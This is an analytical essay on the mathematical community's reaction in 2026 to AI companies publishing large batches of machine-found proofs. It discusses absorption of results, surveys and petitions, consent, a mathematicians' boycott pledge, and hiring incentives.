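Tao worries most about the supply of good problems. On 8 September, the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that AI tools had "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas. Mathematicians look for problems slightly beyond current methods because those are most likely to need a new idea. If a model can solve most problems within reach, mathematicians can no longer use a problem's difficulty to decide where to look.

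Some problems are still too hard for AI, but nobody outside the AI companies can tell which. Tao blamed this partly on the companies' refusal to "disclose their negative results" or reveal how they reach their solutions. He said that even a rumour that someone was working on a problem could now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Like Chu, he feared that researchers would start keeping promising ideas to themselves, which he said would "do serious long-term damage to the future of the field". Willison (2026) quotes Tao as saying that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion".

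OpenAI partly answered him in October by saying how many problems it had tried. A list of the problems the model failed to solve would be more useful than the number, because a supervisor could choose a student's project from it.

By mid-October Tao was also criticising companies for presenting results without anyone who could explain them or answer questions, according to Radar Digital's *Terence Tao warns of mathematics crisis with AI* (2026), citing an interview in The New York Times. He noted that people working on overlapping problems had received no warning of the release. The lack of warning affects absorption as well as fairness, because someone who has spent three years on a question is probably the best available reader of its solution, but is also the person most likely to be too discouraged to read it.

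### Two ideas of progress

These complaints rest on a view of progress that William Thurston set out in his 1994 essay "On proof and progress in mathematics". He compared people who count theorems to someone who prints out the first 10,000 primes. The list is correct but doesn't explain anything about primes. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas 2026) quotes Thurston's conclusion: "What we are producing is human understanding."

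Thurston had also seen how one person's rapid progress can drive others out of a field. As a young man he proved one major result after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. The results were correct and important, but within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because they had heard that he was answering all its questions. He thought plenty of interesting ones remained. When he moved on to three-dimensional geometry, he put much more effort into sharing his way of thinking, and many people joined him. His experience with foliations is the best precedent for what the AHM fears, although Thurston was one person and could change how he worked.

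Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University applies the idea to AI. He calls understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its "residue". Machines can now handle correctness, which he considers the easier half of the work. Reading a proof, repairing it, teaching it and connecting it to other work takes years, and the companies leave that to researchers. He also relays a report from practitioners that companies got disappointing results from training on the published literature and had to commission new texts from mathematicians. If this is right, the companies depend on mathematics that people have worked through and understood.

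Collas is less persuasive about counterexamples, which appear in about a fifth of the families in the October release. He likens them to pruning a branch that grew in the wrong direction, and says they show people where to stop but not where to go next. But OpenAI's May counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture quickly led to five papers by other researchers, so the method behind a counterexample can be as useful as the method behind a proof.

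Thomas Hales, by contrast, says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is the subject's consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Hales is best known for his 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls. The proof used so much computer calculation that the referees could not certify all of it, and he and many colleagues later spent more than a decade producing a formal proof. The formal proof settled the question, even though nobody can hold all the calculations in their head.

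On this view, a true result is progress once people can trust it. Someone about to spend a year trying to prove a false statement only needs to know that it is false. Within two weeks of the zeta-function bound's publication, when very few people can have digested the proof, Tao himself called the bound the biggest advance on its problem in five decades.

Cohn disagrees, writing that an impenetrable solution "is barely progress at all". His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a deep statement about adding and multiplying whole numbers. The wider community could not fully understand the papers, so they have had little impact even if the proof is valid. But readers who couldn't follow the proof also couldn't tell whether it was right. A sound Lean proof removes that doubt, so others can build on the theorem. The example therefore counts more against the October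 manuscripts without a Lean proof than against those with one.

Both views seem right about part of an answer's value. An answer is worth something immediately and usually much more once people understand it, so how long they take to understand it matters in practice.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The best evidence that mathematicians can absorb results quickly comes from a result that OpenAI published three weeks after the October release. A 3-SAT problem has *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, and the task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes 2^*n* attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed positive number *c*.

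OpenAI's model refuted this with a method that takes roughly 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constant factors, the fraction equals 1 for 65,536 variables, where the method saves nothing over trying every possibility, and falls to a half only at around 10^77 variables. The method is useless in practice, but it is interesting for the answer it gives and the idea behind it.

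OpenAI announced the refutation at the start of the week, and by Wednesday 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Both aimed for clarity and did not try to match OpenAI's speed. By then Bernardo Subercaseaux had also worked out a consequence for a more general model of computation. Fortnow describes these responses in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), which recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the argument.

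Simpler accounts continued to appear. On 21 November, less than four weeks after the idea appeared in a company's repository, a blogger with a doctorate in physics outlined the proof for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026). A week later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another refutation that was simpler than the companies' own.

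The answer also created new work, because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those problems may still be hard, as Fortnow points out, but each argument now needs a different basis. He adds that the new method does not help with the travelling salesman problem, where the best known algorithm still takes about 2^*n* steps. Someone had to explain these limits before other people could use the result sensibly.

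### Whether that case is typical

This case probably isn't typical, because few of the 372 families will get as much attention. The hypothesis was a standard assumption, so hundreds of specialists had a reason to look at the proof the day it was released. Anthropic published its own refutation the same week, which gave readers a second version to compare. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, another leading expert, to verify and study its proof.

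Hexagon, an online archive, labels papers by how much of the text AI wrote and how well people understand them. When Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) first appeared there on 27 October, its label was "Human understanding: some parts".

A famous proof can still be hard to digest. The Unique Games paper was at least as famous in the same community, but Moshkovitz needed an AI model's help to work out what its main test did. On 18 October theHigherGeometer (2026) posted extracts on Mastodon from a blogger's reaction to the release. The blogger, apparently Bill Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, found most of the papers, perhaps all, hard to read "even by experts". He predicted that people would eventually produce enlightening versions, but added that "This will take time."

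How quickly mathematicians absorb a result seems to depend on how many experts care about it and whether they can extract a short core argument from the proof. The proof about Siegel zeros had both advantages, and a sketch of it appeared within two weeks. Looking only at the celebrated families will make absorption seem faster than it is, so a fair test would be to choose 20 families at random and count how many have an independent explanation a year after the release.

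### Better write-ups

The easiest remedy is to have AI explain the proofs better. Fortnow thinks Anthropic's Claude may be worse than OpenAI's internal model at finding proofs but is better at writing them up, and he has posted Claude's rewrites of some of the papers. The blogger whom theHigherGeometer quotes asks why OpenAI did not do the same.

A company pays for a better paper once, and every reader benefits. If a clearer version saves each reader ten hours, and five people read one paper from each family, they save 18,600 hours in total, or about ten working years.

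A fluent explanation can still be wrong even when the theorem has a Lean proof, because Lean verifies the theorem but not the prose around it. Clear writing reduces the reader's work, but Cohn also warns that nobody can absorb deep understanding passively from a book, a video or even a personal tutor.

Automatic checking could free people to read for ideas instead of errors. In August, in *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a registry that helps outsiders tell whether a Lean file proves what its author claims. In November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on OpenAI's code. But people can also learn by checking proofs. Fortnow assumes that a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise, and says that working through early versions of two famous theorems this way forced him to understand them. If a computer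 has already removed the doubt, he has one less reason to work through the proof.

### ProofForum and credit for explaining

Marco Trombetti, a professor in Naples, has built a website where people can post AI-generated proofs for others to correct, simplify and explain. He describes it in *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) as something like a GitHub for proofs. It would record failed attempts as well as successes, which could keep several groups from each paying to rediscover the same argument. It would also give people visible credit for what he calls "humanization", such as turning 50 pages of AI output into five that a student can learn from.

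ProofForum organises readers but doesn't increase their number. Trombetti has posted AI-written solutions to group theory problems without checking every detail himself, partly as an experiment. If many people do the same, ProofForum's backlog could become longer than the one it was meant to clear.

More mathematicians will take on the work of reading and explaining AI results if it helps their careers. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of academic credit that proving an open problem has earned in the past. Radar Digital reported that in October the mathematician Shaoming Guo announced plans for a journal that would require Lean proofs and put understanding ahead of being first. Grants for explaining AI results would also help, but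 they last a year or two, and young mathematicians need to know that hiring committees will value the work afterwards.

This remedy is probably the most important, because the number of readers could fall. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, asks who will have the expertise, time and incentive to study a growing supply of difficult work. He fears that whole areas could lose the people who teach and question them, even while the papers remain freely available. Such areas would be hard to rebuild, since new experts mostly learn from existing ones.

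### Slower release

Releasing the results more slowly would not by itself have reduced the hours people need to absorb them. OpenAI would also have held the unpublished answers for longer, whereas with the results on GitHub, people can at least choose what to read first.

Tao once favoured something closer to the opposite. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that he suggested automatically generated libraries of rough proofs for people to refine. He compared making AI write publishable papers to refitting cars for streets designed for people. The October repository could serve as such a library if OpenAI presented it as raw material. Huiberts would presumably still object, because she calls the files "exhaust fumes" from the company's testing and does not want them released in that state.

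A delay is worthwhile if the company uses it to prepare the results. OpenAI could have warned people known to be working on a problem, which would have addressed one of Tao's complaints with little effort. It could also have found someone to read and explain each main result. At 20 hours per family, about eight full-time mathematicians could have read one paper from every family in six months. At 100 hours, it would have taken about 41. They would have had to come from dozens of specialities, and many would have worked part-time, but OpenAI could afford 4,000 attempts at open problems, so it could probably have paid them.

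## Whether mathematicians wanted the work done

Mathematicians might wish that OpenAI had left the problems alone, even if they had time to study every result in the October release. The AHM implied this when it wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Surveys can help test whether that is true of the profession. The sentence is also a moral complaint, which is justified only if OpenAI ought to have asked mathematicians.

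Taken literally, the claim is false, because some mathematicians did ask. Mathematicians wrote the First Proof problems to test AI systems, and OpenAI's model attempted them in February. The October release answers a famous question about an infinite group called Thompson's group *F*. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of gut feelings from the days after the release, the group theorist Xiaolei Wu recalls trying "many times using ChatGPT" to settle that question.

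But asking a chatbot about one problem is different from asking a company to work through 4,000. The AHM presumably meant that the profession as a whole had not asked for this. No organisation could ask on behalf of all mathematicians, so a more useful question is how many of them would have agreed to the work.

### The Advisory Group's survey

The largest survey seems to be the Advisory Group's. AGMAI put a form on its website when it announced itself on 21 September and asked mathematicians to reply as soon as possible. Hairer linked to the form in his blog post the next day. The group published its recommendations on 29 September, so people had about a week to reply. About 600 did, and the sample is limited to people who heard about the form in time and cared enough to fill it in.

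AGMAI had asked mathematicians about a situation in which OpenAI already had many results and had announced this without giving details. Someone who wished that OpenAI had never tried the problems could still have wanted it to publish the answers, so support for a prompt release does not show that people wanted the work done.

A "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, but a plurality can be less than half. For example, if 250 of 600 people favoured one approach, 200 another and 150 a third, the most popular approach would have a clear plurality with 42%.

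The group's request that companies stop testing advanced problems on internal models is closer to the AHM's complaint. But that request appears before the recommendations, so the plurality's agreement may not cover it. If it doesn't, the level of support for the request is unknown.

### Other surveys

No survey from 2026 seems to have asked mathematicians whether they wanted a company to attempt open problems in bulk, but several covered related questions.

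For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October. They sent a form from MIT to colleagues at other universities, who passed it on to their departments. About 70% of respondents (186 of 266) said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

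That figure is alarming, though worried people had more reason to fill in the form. Respondents were also not asked whether AI was the cause, although most probably had it in mind because the survey was about AI. Nearly all of them replied before the October release. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey "an informal temperature check" and warn against general claims about what mathematicians believe.

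Many of these young mathematicians are also customers of the AI companies, but people may use a tool because their competitors do and still wish that nobody had it. Of the 181 who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% used their own money (about 112 people, or 42% of all respondents). One respondent who had written up proofs discovered by AI thought the papers were good for a CV but was "not proud of them".

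De Bie's *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026) examined mathematicians' use of AI rather than their opinions of it. It covered every new arXiv paper in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September. Of the 152 papers, 53 (35%) disclosed using AI for the mathematics, six stated that the authors had used none, and 85 had no statement about AI. If the disclosures are accurate, the share of papers that used AI for the mathematics was between 35% and 91%.

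Mathematicians as a body therefore do not appear to reject help from AI. But these authors chose to use it on their own problems, which is different from wanting OpenAI to solve everyone else's.

After the release, Hagen's *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026) invited mathematicians to describe their views along with their jobs and circumstances, to see how one affects the other. Hagen says it is not a rigorous survey. One anonymous reader asked for proper statistics and admitted to being confused about what people think "beyond the few who are vocal about their opinions".

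In November theHigherGeometer shared an anonymous poll open only to people who had published in a mathematics journal in the previous five years. This keeps out casual respondents but, as theHigherGeometer points out, it also excludes people who have finished a doctorate and are waiting for a journal to accept their first paper, who have more at stake than almost anyone.

### What the signatures show

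The AHM and the two declarations have far more supporters than any of these surveys had respondents. A rough estimate of the number of research mathematicians helps show what share of the profession those supporters represent.

Craven's counts of arXiv postings suggest about 60,000 mathematics papers a year. The 152 papers in De Bie's study had around 300 authors, or about two each, so a year's papers would list about 120,000 authors, counting repeats. If research mathematicians average two papers a year, there are about 60,000 of them. The total would be 30,000 if they averaged four papers and 120,000 if they averaged one.

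| Group | People | Share of 30,000 | Share of 60,000 | Share of 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHM members, 21 October | 1,008 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Leiden Declaration signatories, 24 November | 4,445 | 15% | 7% | 4% |
| Fields medallists' declaration signatories, 22 September | nearly 8,000 | 27% | 13% | 7% |

Even these shares are a little too high for the declarations, because some signatories are not mathematicians. In late November, the newest names on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* included an associate professor at a medical school. The three groups also overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

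The share of mathematicians who signed a declaration does not measure support for it, because opponents had no way to record their disagreement. If there are 60,000 mathematicians, the 52,000 who did not sign the medallists' text might disagree with it, agree but dislike petitions, or never have heard of it. Answers from 400 mathematicians chosen at random would show the profession's view to within about five percentage points, but 8,000 voluntary signatures cannot, because nobody knows how the signatories differ from other mathematicians.

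Publicity also affects the number of signatures. Tao announced the medallists' declaration with an invitation to sign and a link to an article in The Economist. The declaration came out three days after the Navier–Stokes news and had more than 7,200 signatories within five days. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, had far fewer after almost six months. Mathematicians were paying more attention in September, which probably explains the gap better than any difference in how convincing they found the two texts.

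Mathematicians who didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter did not necessarily approve of what OpenAI did. Gowers (2026) explained his decision on 17 September in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. Twelve days later he was one of the nine advisers who asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on internal models. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, wrote on Proofs and Prompts that he completely agreed with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding, but their declaration left him "completely dissatisfied". He thought they should have called for changes to how universities reward people for producing papers.

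AHM members are an even more selective group, since they have to give up working with AI companies. Gatherings on the other side may be selective too. The 32-person Harvard summit had a working group on collaboration with AI labs, and people who objected to such collaboration on principle might not have wanted to attend.

### Opinions inside the profession

Individual mathematicians are often hard to sort into those who wanted the work done and those who did not. Najib Idrissi uses AI models so much that he has finally started on research ideas he had left in his notes for years, but he is extremely worried about the technology's wider effects. He imagines an AI system settling a question about configuration spaces, his own subject, that had bothered him for years. He would certainly be interested, but he would not consider the work finished until he understood why the answer was true. He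 still values knowing that a statement is true, unlike people who think only understanding counts.

Isabelle Gallagher is much more hostile to AI, which she compares to doping. She asks how much environmental damage mathematicians are prepared to impose on humanity to have their questions answered. She blames her colleagues as well as the companies. Gallagher describes "super-prompters" who could set thousands of AI agents to work on doctoral topics and on problems that other people are already studying. Her alternative, "slow maths", would reward ideas, proofreading and rewriting as much as the final proof.

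One reader replied that governments might stop paying for slow maths if it had fewer links with other sciences. The reader also thought it hypocritical of mathematicians to change position after decades of promoting their subject as useful. Gallagher heads the French Mathematical Society, but her essay does not establish what its members think. The European Mathematical Society had celebrated the Navier–Stokes solution.

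The October results delighted some mathematicians. Roman Sauer found that two of OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions, to seemingly unrelated problems, relied on a trick from one of his papers. The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of geometric space, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He concluded that mathematicians should "radically expand" their idea of what they do. Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and said he had considered the zeta-function theorem science fiction.

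Others had mixed feelings. Nicholas Williams welcomed "a lot of new facts" but was sad for people who like solving problems. Henry Bradford felt bewildered and feared that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

Etingof and Gerovitch, writing a day before the release, also had mixed views, calling the growth in knowledge "extremely exciting" but saying it came "at a steep price". They respect the choice of colleagues they call "AI-vegan mathematicians". The AHM's sentence refers to "mathematicians" without qualification, so it includes all these people, several of whom wanted the theorems but disliked how OpenAI produced or released them.

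### Whether OpenAI needed consent

Medical researchers need consent from the patients they experiment on, but not from other medical researchers. Consent usually matters when a project uses something that belongs to a person or imposes a burden that the person cannot reasonably avoid. A project does not need other researchers' consent just because it might solve a problem before they do.

By this standard, OpenAI did not need permission to attempt a published conjecture, which nobody owns, but using ideas that people share in private does require permission. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues described a research group that had decided to work on a problem with little AI involvement. The group presented its unfinished work to a visiting student, who then sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. The student should have asked first, because the group had shared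 its ideas for discussion and had already chosen how it wanted to work.

Henry Wilton makes the best argument for treating public problems in a similar way. In Proofs and Prompts, he calls them a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries. They give the field structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and OpenAI used up hundreds of them in one evening.

Good problems take work to find, but the people who pose them generally want answers, and a person who solves a problem uses it up just as much as an AI does. AI has mainly changed how fast problems are solved. Fishing communities handle a similar difficulty by setting quotas, without requiring each boat to get permission from all the others. Wilton's argument could support a rule about pace or advance warning, but mathematicians have not agreed on one, and scientists and engineers who want the answers would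 also deserve a say in such a rule.

A problem can also remain useful after somebody solves it. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He began with cubes, unaware that Euler had proved that case more than 200 years earlier. He noticed that if you list the squares, cubes or higher powers and repeatedly take the differences between neighbours, you eventually reach a constant. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 give 3, 5, 7 and then 2, 2. Euler's earlier proof did not spoil this discovery for him. A doctoral student has less freedom to work on solved problems, because a thesis has to contain something new.

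### Papers as training data

The case for consent is stronger when a company trains a model on people's papers. The Leiden group wants companies to get consent, and wants publishing agreements to let authors opt out. Wilton calls it a "basic financial injustice" that companies built valuable models from reasoning that mathematicians had made free to read.

Mathematicians do not normally need permission to learn from a paper or use its ideas, as long as they give credit. Much of the disagreement is about whether training a model on a paper is more like reading it or copying it. Some authors have published under licences that let anyone reuse their text, even commercially, with attribution. This is a form of legal permission, though many of them cannot have expected their work to be used to train a model.

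Each author can give or refuse consent only for their own papers, so a survey could not settle the matter. If 90% of mathematicians were happy for OpenAI to use their work, the other 10% could still object.

But this complaint is about how OpenAI built the model. It would be just as strong if OpenAI had never tried an open problem, and it would disappear if a company published the same 722 manuscripts using a model trained only on papers it had permission to use. It therefore does not support the AHM's sentence, which is about the work of solving the problems.

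### Work that falls on other people

OpenAI also created work for people who had not agreed to do it. Wilton cares about at least 13 of the problems on its list, and expects checking and digesting those proofs to take months. Three days before the release, Idrissi had written that somebody has to find the useful results, connect them and explain them. In the early-career survey, pressure on reviewing was among the most widely shared worries, whatever respondents thought of AI.

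Some people cannot sensibly ignore OpenAI's papers, even though nobody has to read them. A student whose thesis problem is on the list, for example, needs to know whether the proof is right before spending another year on the problem. The Advisory Group says that companies create "negative externalities" when they treat results as marketing. Economists use the term for harm to people who had no part in a decision.

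Human authors also create work for their readers without asking. But they have usually tried to understand and explain their proofs, and many referee other people's papers in return. A company that does neither should pay for the work it causes or do more of that work itself before publishing. OpenAI's $5 million is a start. If it paid enough and improved the papers, this complaint would lose most of its force, even though nobody had asked for the results.

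The AHM's criticism of the release needs this version of the complaint. OpenAI could easily have foreseen that hundreds of difficult papers would leave other people with a lot of work. The AHM could instead base its call to stop working with OpenAI on the training data, because an author has good reason not to help a company that used their papers without permission. Neither argument depends on the claim that OpenAI should have asked before trying to solve a public problem.

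## Whether refusal can work

Authors who object to how OpenAI used their papers can refuse to help the company even if refusing changes nothing. But the AHM also wants results, and on its home page it calls for "large-scale coordination" as well as individual action. Refusal could work by depriving companies of expertise and publicity, by changing what journals and hiring committees reward, or by making it safer for other mathematicians to abstain from AI.

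### What companies need from mathematicians

A month before the AHM formed, about 40 people, many of them leading mathematicians, met for a day at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to discuss what people would do once AI was far better than them at research. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* describes the meeting. One of its organisers, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced in July, while receiving a major mathematics prize, that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety. Melanie Matchett Wood, who later joined the Advisory Group, had helped prepare a human-written version of the unit-distance proof. She told the newspaper that the best models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and hurry through the hard ones.

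OpenAI therefore had a use for mathematicians who could explain its results, but it has less need of them to check proofs, because Lean can do much of that work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls receiving a write-up of a theorem he had hoped to prove since 2016. The theorem is about how quickly the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. Yuen was too busy to read the write-up before the result became public. He presumed the proof was correct, partly because there was supposedly a Lean version. His silence did not delay the announcement, and a deliberate refusal probably would not have either.

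The proof also started where Yuen's own paper had stopped. A mathematician who turns down a job at OpenAI still cannot withdraw a published theorem. Later work by outsiders can help the company too. After OpenAI found a nonsofic group in August, Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun quickly published a paper that simplified the result and built on it, according to The Washington Post. Mathematicians normally do this with an interesting theorem. To deny OpenAI this kind of help, they would have to ignore its theorems, which the AHM has not asked them to do.

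A boycott also has to include nearly everyone who could help. Suppose 20 people are qualified to explain a result and each has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 refuse is about 12%. If only three are qualified, it is about 73%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that refusal works best in small specialities, or where people agree to refuse together. AHM members are probably only a few per cent of research mathematicians, so most fields still have plenty of experts for a company to ask.

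### The release of 26 October

OpenAI announced three more results 19 days after the AHM asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to turn through every direction, and Hong Wang had won a Fields Medal earlier in the year partly for proving the three-dimensional case. Another refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The third was a proof that certain quantum field theories, including the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exist as consistent mathematical objects.

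The model found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, so OpenAI was still running internal models on open problems after both the Advisory Group and the AHM had objected. But it had changed how it published the answers. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "raw research data", whereas on 6 October the company had called the papers "new mathematical results". OpenAI had also asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organising groups to understand each discovery and advising on how to release it.

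The shepherds recommended different approaches. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026) ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs, but researchers dislike how it released them"), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Verge, describes all three. OpenAI published the mathematics directly and left researchers to organise their own efforts to interpret it. It planned to assemble an outside group for the computer science result. The physicists decided to hold back the AI-written text and write the paper themselves.

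This is an improvement on publishing 722 manuscripts in one evening. Each result had specialists with some responsibility for explaining it, which answers part of Tao's complaint about companies that present results nobody can discuss. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that OpenAI also said it did not "seek academic credit" for discoveries by its internal models. Three results are much easier to handle than 372 families, though, so it is unclear whether the company could use shepherds for another release as large as October's.

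The arrangement also gave OpenAI a new kind of influence, because it chose the shepherds. The company acknowledged that this affected who got involved first and created an "asymmetry of information". IT之家 reported that researchers who spoke to The Verge were excited by the science but tired of OpenAI's methods, and that many asked why the company had to pick the experts. Pearl suggests that the plan, taken to extremes, could resemble the warlord's rationing of water to his thirsty subjects in *Mad Max: Fury Road*.

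OpenAI attributed the changes to feedback from academic communities, but that description is too vague to show whether the AHM had any influence. The new process seems to respond more to people who wanted better explanations than to those who wanted everyone to leave. The physicists got control over a manuscript by agreeing to work on it. If they had refused, OpenAI could have looked for other physicists or published the AI-written version.

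The AHM may have strengthened the position of people who disagree with it, since a company plausibly has more reason to offer good terms to willing experts if it fears that the rest will refuse to work with it. But the clearer examples of influence come from criticism without a boycott. Hairer traces the Advisory Group to OpenAI's response to the Fields medallists, who had not promised to refuse anything. When mathematicians complained in August about missing credit, OpenAI told Scientific American that it would make "small updates" to the paper that week.

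### Other companies and other experts

A mathematician who leaves OpenAI can take the same skills to one of its rivals. The AHM's compulsory pledge rules this out, but it binds only members.

Tristan Buckmaster's work shows how hard it can be to decide what to refuse. He had publicly questioned OpenAI's conduct over the Navier–Stokes equations, but he kept using AI. On 20 November he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can develop a singularity without an outside force, as Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). OpenAI's September solution had needed such a force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the corresponding result for the Euler equations.

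Buckmaster had said in September that his work with Alpöge was purely personal, with no official involvement by either employer. An AHM member would not obviously break the pledge by writing a paper with a friend who worked at Anthropic, but the paper would give Anthropic's models excellent publicity, which members promise not to provide.

Google DeepMind also found an expert willing to help. On 2 December it posted two number theory papers, one of which proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture predicts how often different class groups occur, where a class group measures how far a number system departs from unique factorisation into primes. Radar Digital reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents, which did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4. Two months after the AHM's call, leading companies could still get specialist help. Other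 experts may have refused without it becoming public, since a company has no reason to name people who turned it down.

### Why it is hard to abstain alone

Suppose two young mathematicians apply for the same job, and each can choose whether to use AI in their research. The table gives each applicant's overall benefit, with the first applicant's number first. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

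| | Second applicant abstains | Second applicant uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First applicant uses AI | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second applicant abstains, the first gets 4 by using AI and 3 by abstaining. If the second uses AI, the first gets 2 by using it too and 1 by abstaining. Using AI is therefore better for each applicant, whatever the other does. Both end up with 2, although both would have had 3 if neither had used it. Economists call this a collective-action problem because each person's sensible choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone.

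The drop from 3 to 2 represents what the applicants lose when both use AI. There is still only one job and neither has an advantage, but both may have learned less and enjoyed their work less. Mathematicians who think AI deepens their understanding would put a higher number in that cell. If it were 4 for each applicant, both would use AI and be better off, so there would be no problem to solve. The table leaves out everyone else, including people who might benefit from the theorems.

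A public promise can change these numbers by making it embarrassing to use AI. Suppose that an applicant who breaks a promise loses 1.5 points in reputation. If both have promised to abstain, an applicant who uses AI now gets 2.5 if the other abstains and 0.5 if the other also uses it. Abstaining is better in both cases, so both applicants can keep their promise and get 3.

But the penalty works only if somebody discovers the broken promise. If colleagues discover one in ten, the penalty has to be more than 10 points to have the same effect, which is far more than the job is worth in this example. The AI-free caucus is also a small part of the profession, so a member applying for a job will usually face competitors who never made the promise and aren't affected by it.

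The AHM could reduce this risk with a promise that takes effect only when, say, 80% of the doctoral students in a field have signed, so that nobody would have to abstain alone. But the promise might never take effect, and it would not suit people who object to AI regardless of what their colleagues do.

OpenAI is meanwhile making AI cheaper to use. Its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers at selected institutions free access to the company's leading models. Many young mathematicians had been paying for their own subscriptions. If free access is worth half a point to someone who uses AI, the penalty for breaking a promise must exceed 1.5 points, rather than 1, before abstaining becomes the better choice.

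### What hiring committees could reward

A department can change the numbers without asking anyone to promise anything. The 32 mathematicians at October's Harvard summit spent much of their report on how to do this, and said departments could act on some of their suggestions immediately.

Harvard CMSA's most useful proposal for abstainers is to value "the expertise gained from independent proofs and meaningful partial progress", even when AI-generated work covers the same ground. A student who spends two years on a theorem and then sees a model prove it first would still get credit for what they had learned. The report also says mathematicians should stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, especially if AI tools could have produced the argument with little work.

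In the example above, such a policy might raise the lone abstainer's benefit from 1 to 2.5. An applicant would then do better by abstaining if the competitor uses AI (2.5 rather than 2), but by using AI if the competitor abstains (4 rather than 3). The likely outcome is that some people use AI and others don't. The policy can therefore help abstainers without persuading everyone to abstain.

This approach is also easier to enforce than a ban. A committee cannot tell whether a candidate used ChatGPT two years ago, but it can ask the candidate to explain a proof and answer questions about it. The Harvard group suggests adding statements about communication or explanatory videos to job applications. It also says departments might accept research statements that leave out future plans. The report does not explain that idea there, but it could help candidates who fear that someone with an AI model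 will carry out their plans first.

The Harvard and AHM programmes have more in common than the two groups' views of the companies suggest. Both put human understanding and students first. The Harvard group also wants people to be able to contribute to mathematics without AI, which the AI-free caucus could easily support. The Harvard group says that authors should together understand their paper in detail and that neither Lean nor an AI checker can take over this responsibility.

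The Harvard group and the AHM disagree most clearly about careers. The Harvard group wants flexible leave, joint appointments and internships that would make it easier to move between universities and industry. An AHM member could not accept such a post at a commercial AI company. The Harvard group would also give credit to people who develop new ways of using AI in mathematics or turn a verified AI proof into readable prose. An AHM member outside the caucus could do that rewriting, provided the words were their own.

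The Harvard group left publication and undergraduate teaching to possible future summits. These overlap with two of the three main topics that the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) chose for its working groups in September, so the AHM can propose rules where the other programme has not yet done so. Its proposals would probably have more influence if people outside the AHM could adopt them without accepting the whole pledge. For example, a journal could require authors to understand and explain their proofs without asking them to boycott OpenAI.

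The Harvard suggestions also have drawbacks. Committees would have to judge videos, expository work and software instead of relying mainly on lists of theorems, and the report says the changes may put greater burdens on faculty. Neither group can make a department follow its advice.

### Effects of the pledge so far

There is no evidence yet that the pledge has made anyone leave an AI company. The Association for Human Mathematics publishes its members' names but not whether they gave up paid work to join. Its membership total does not distinguish between a number theorist who never wanted to advise OpenAI and can sign without changing anything, and a consultant who may lose a large part of their income by signing.

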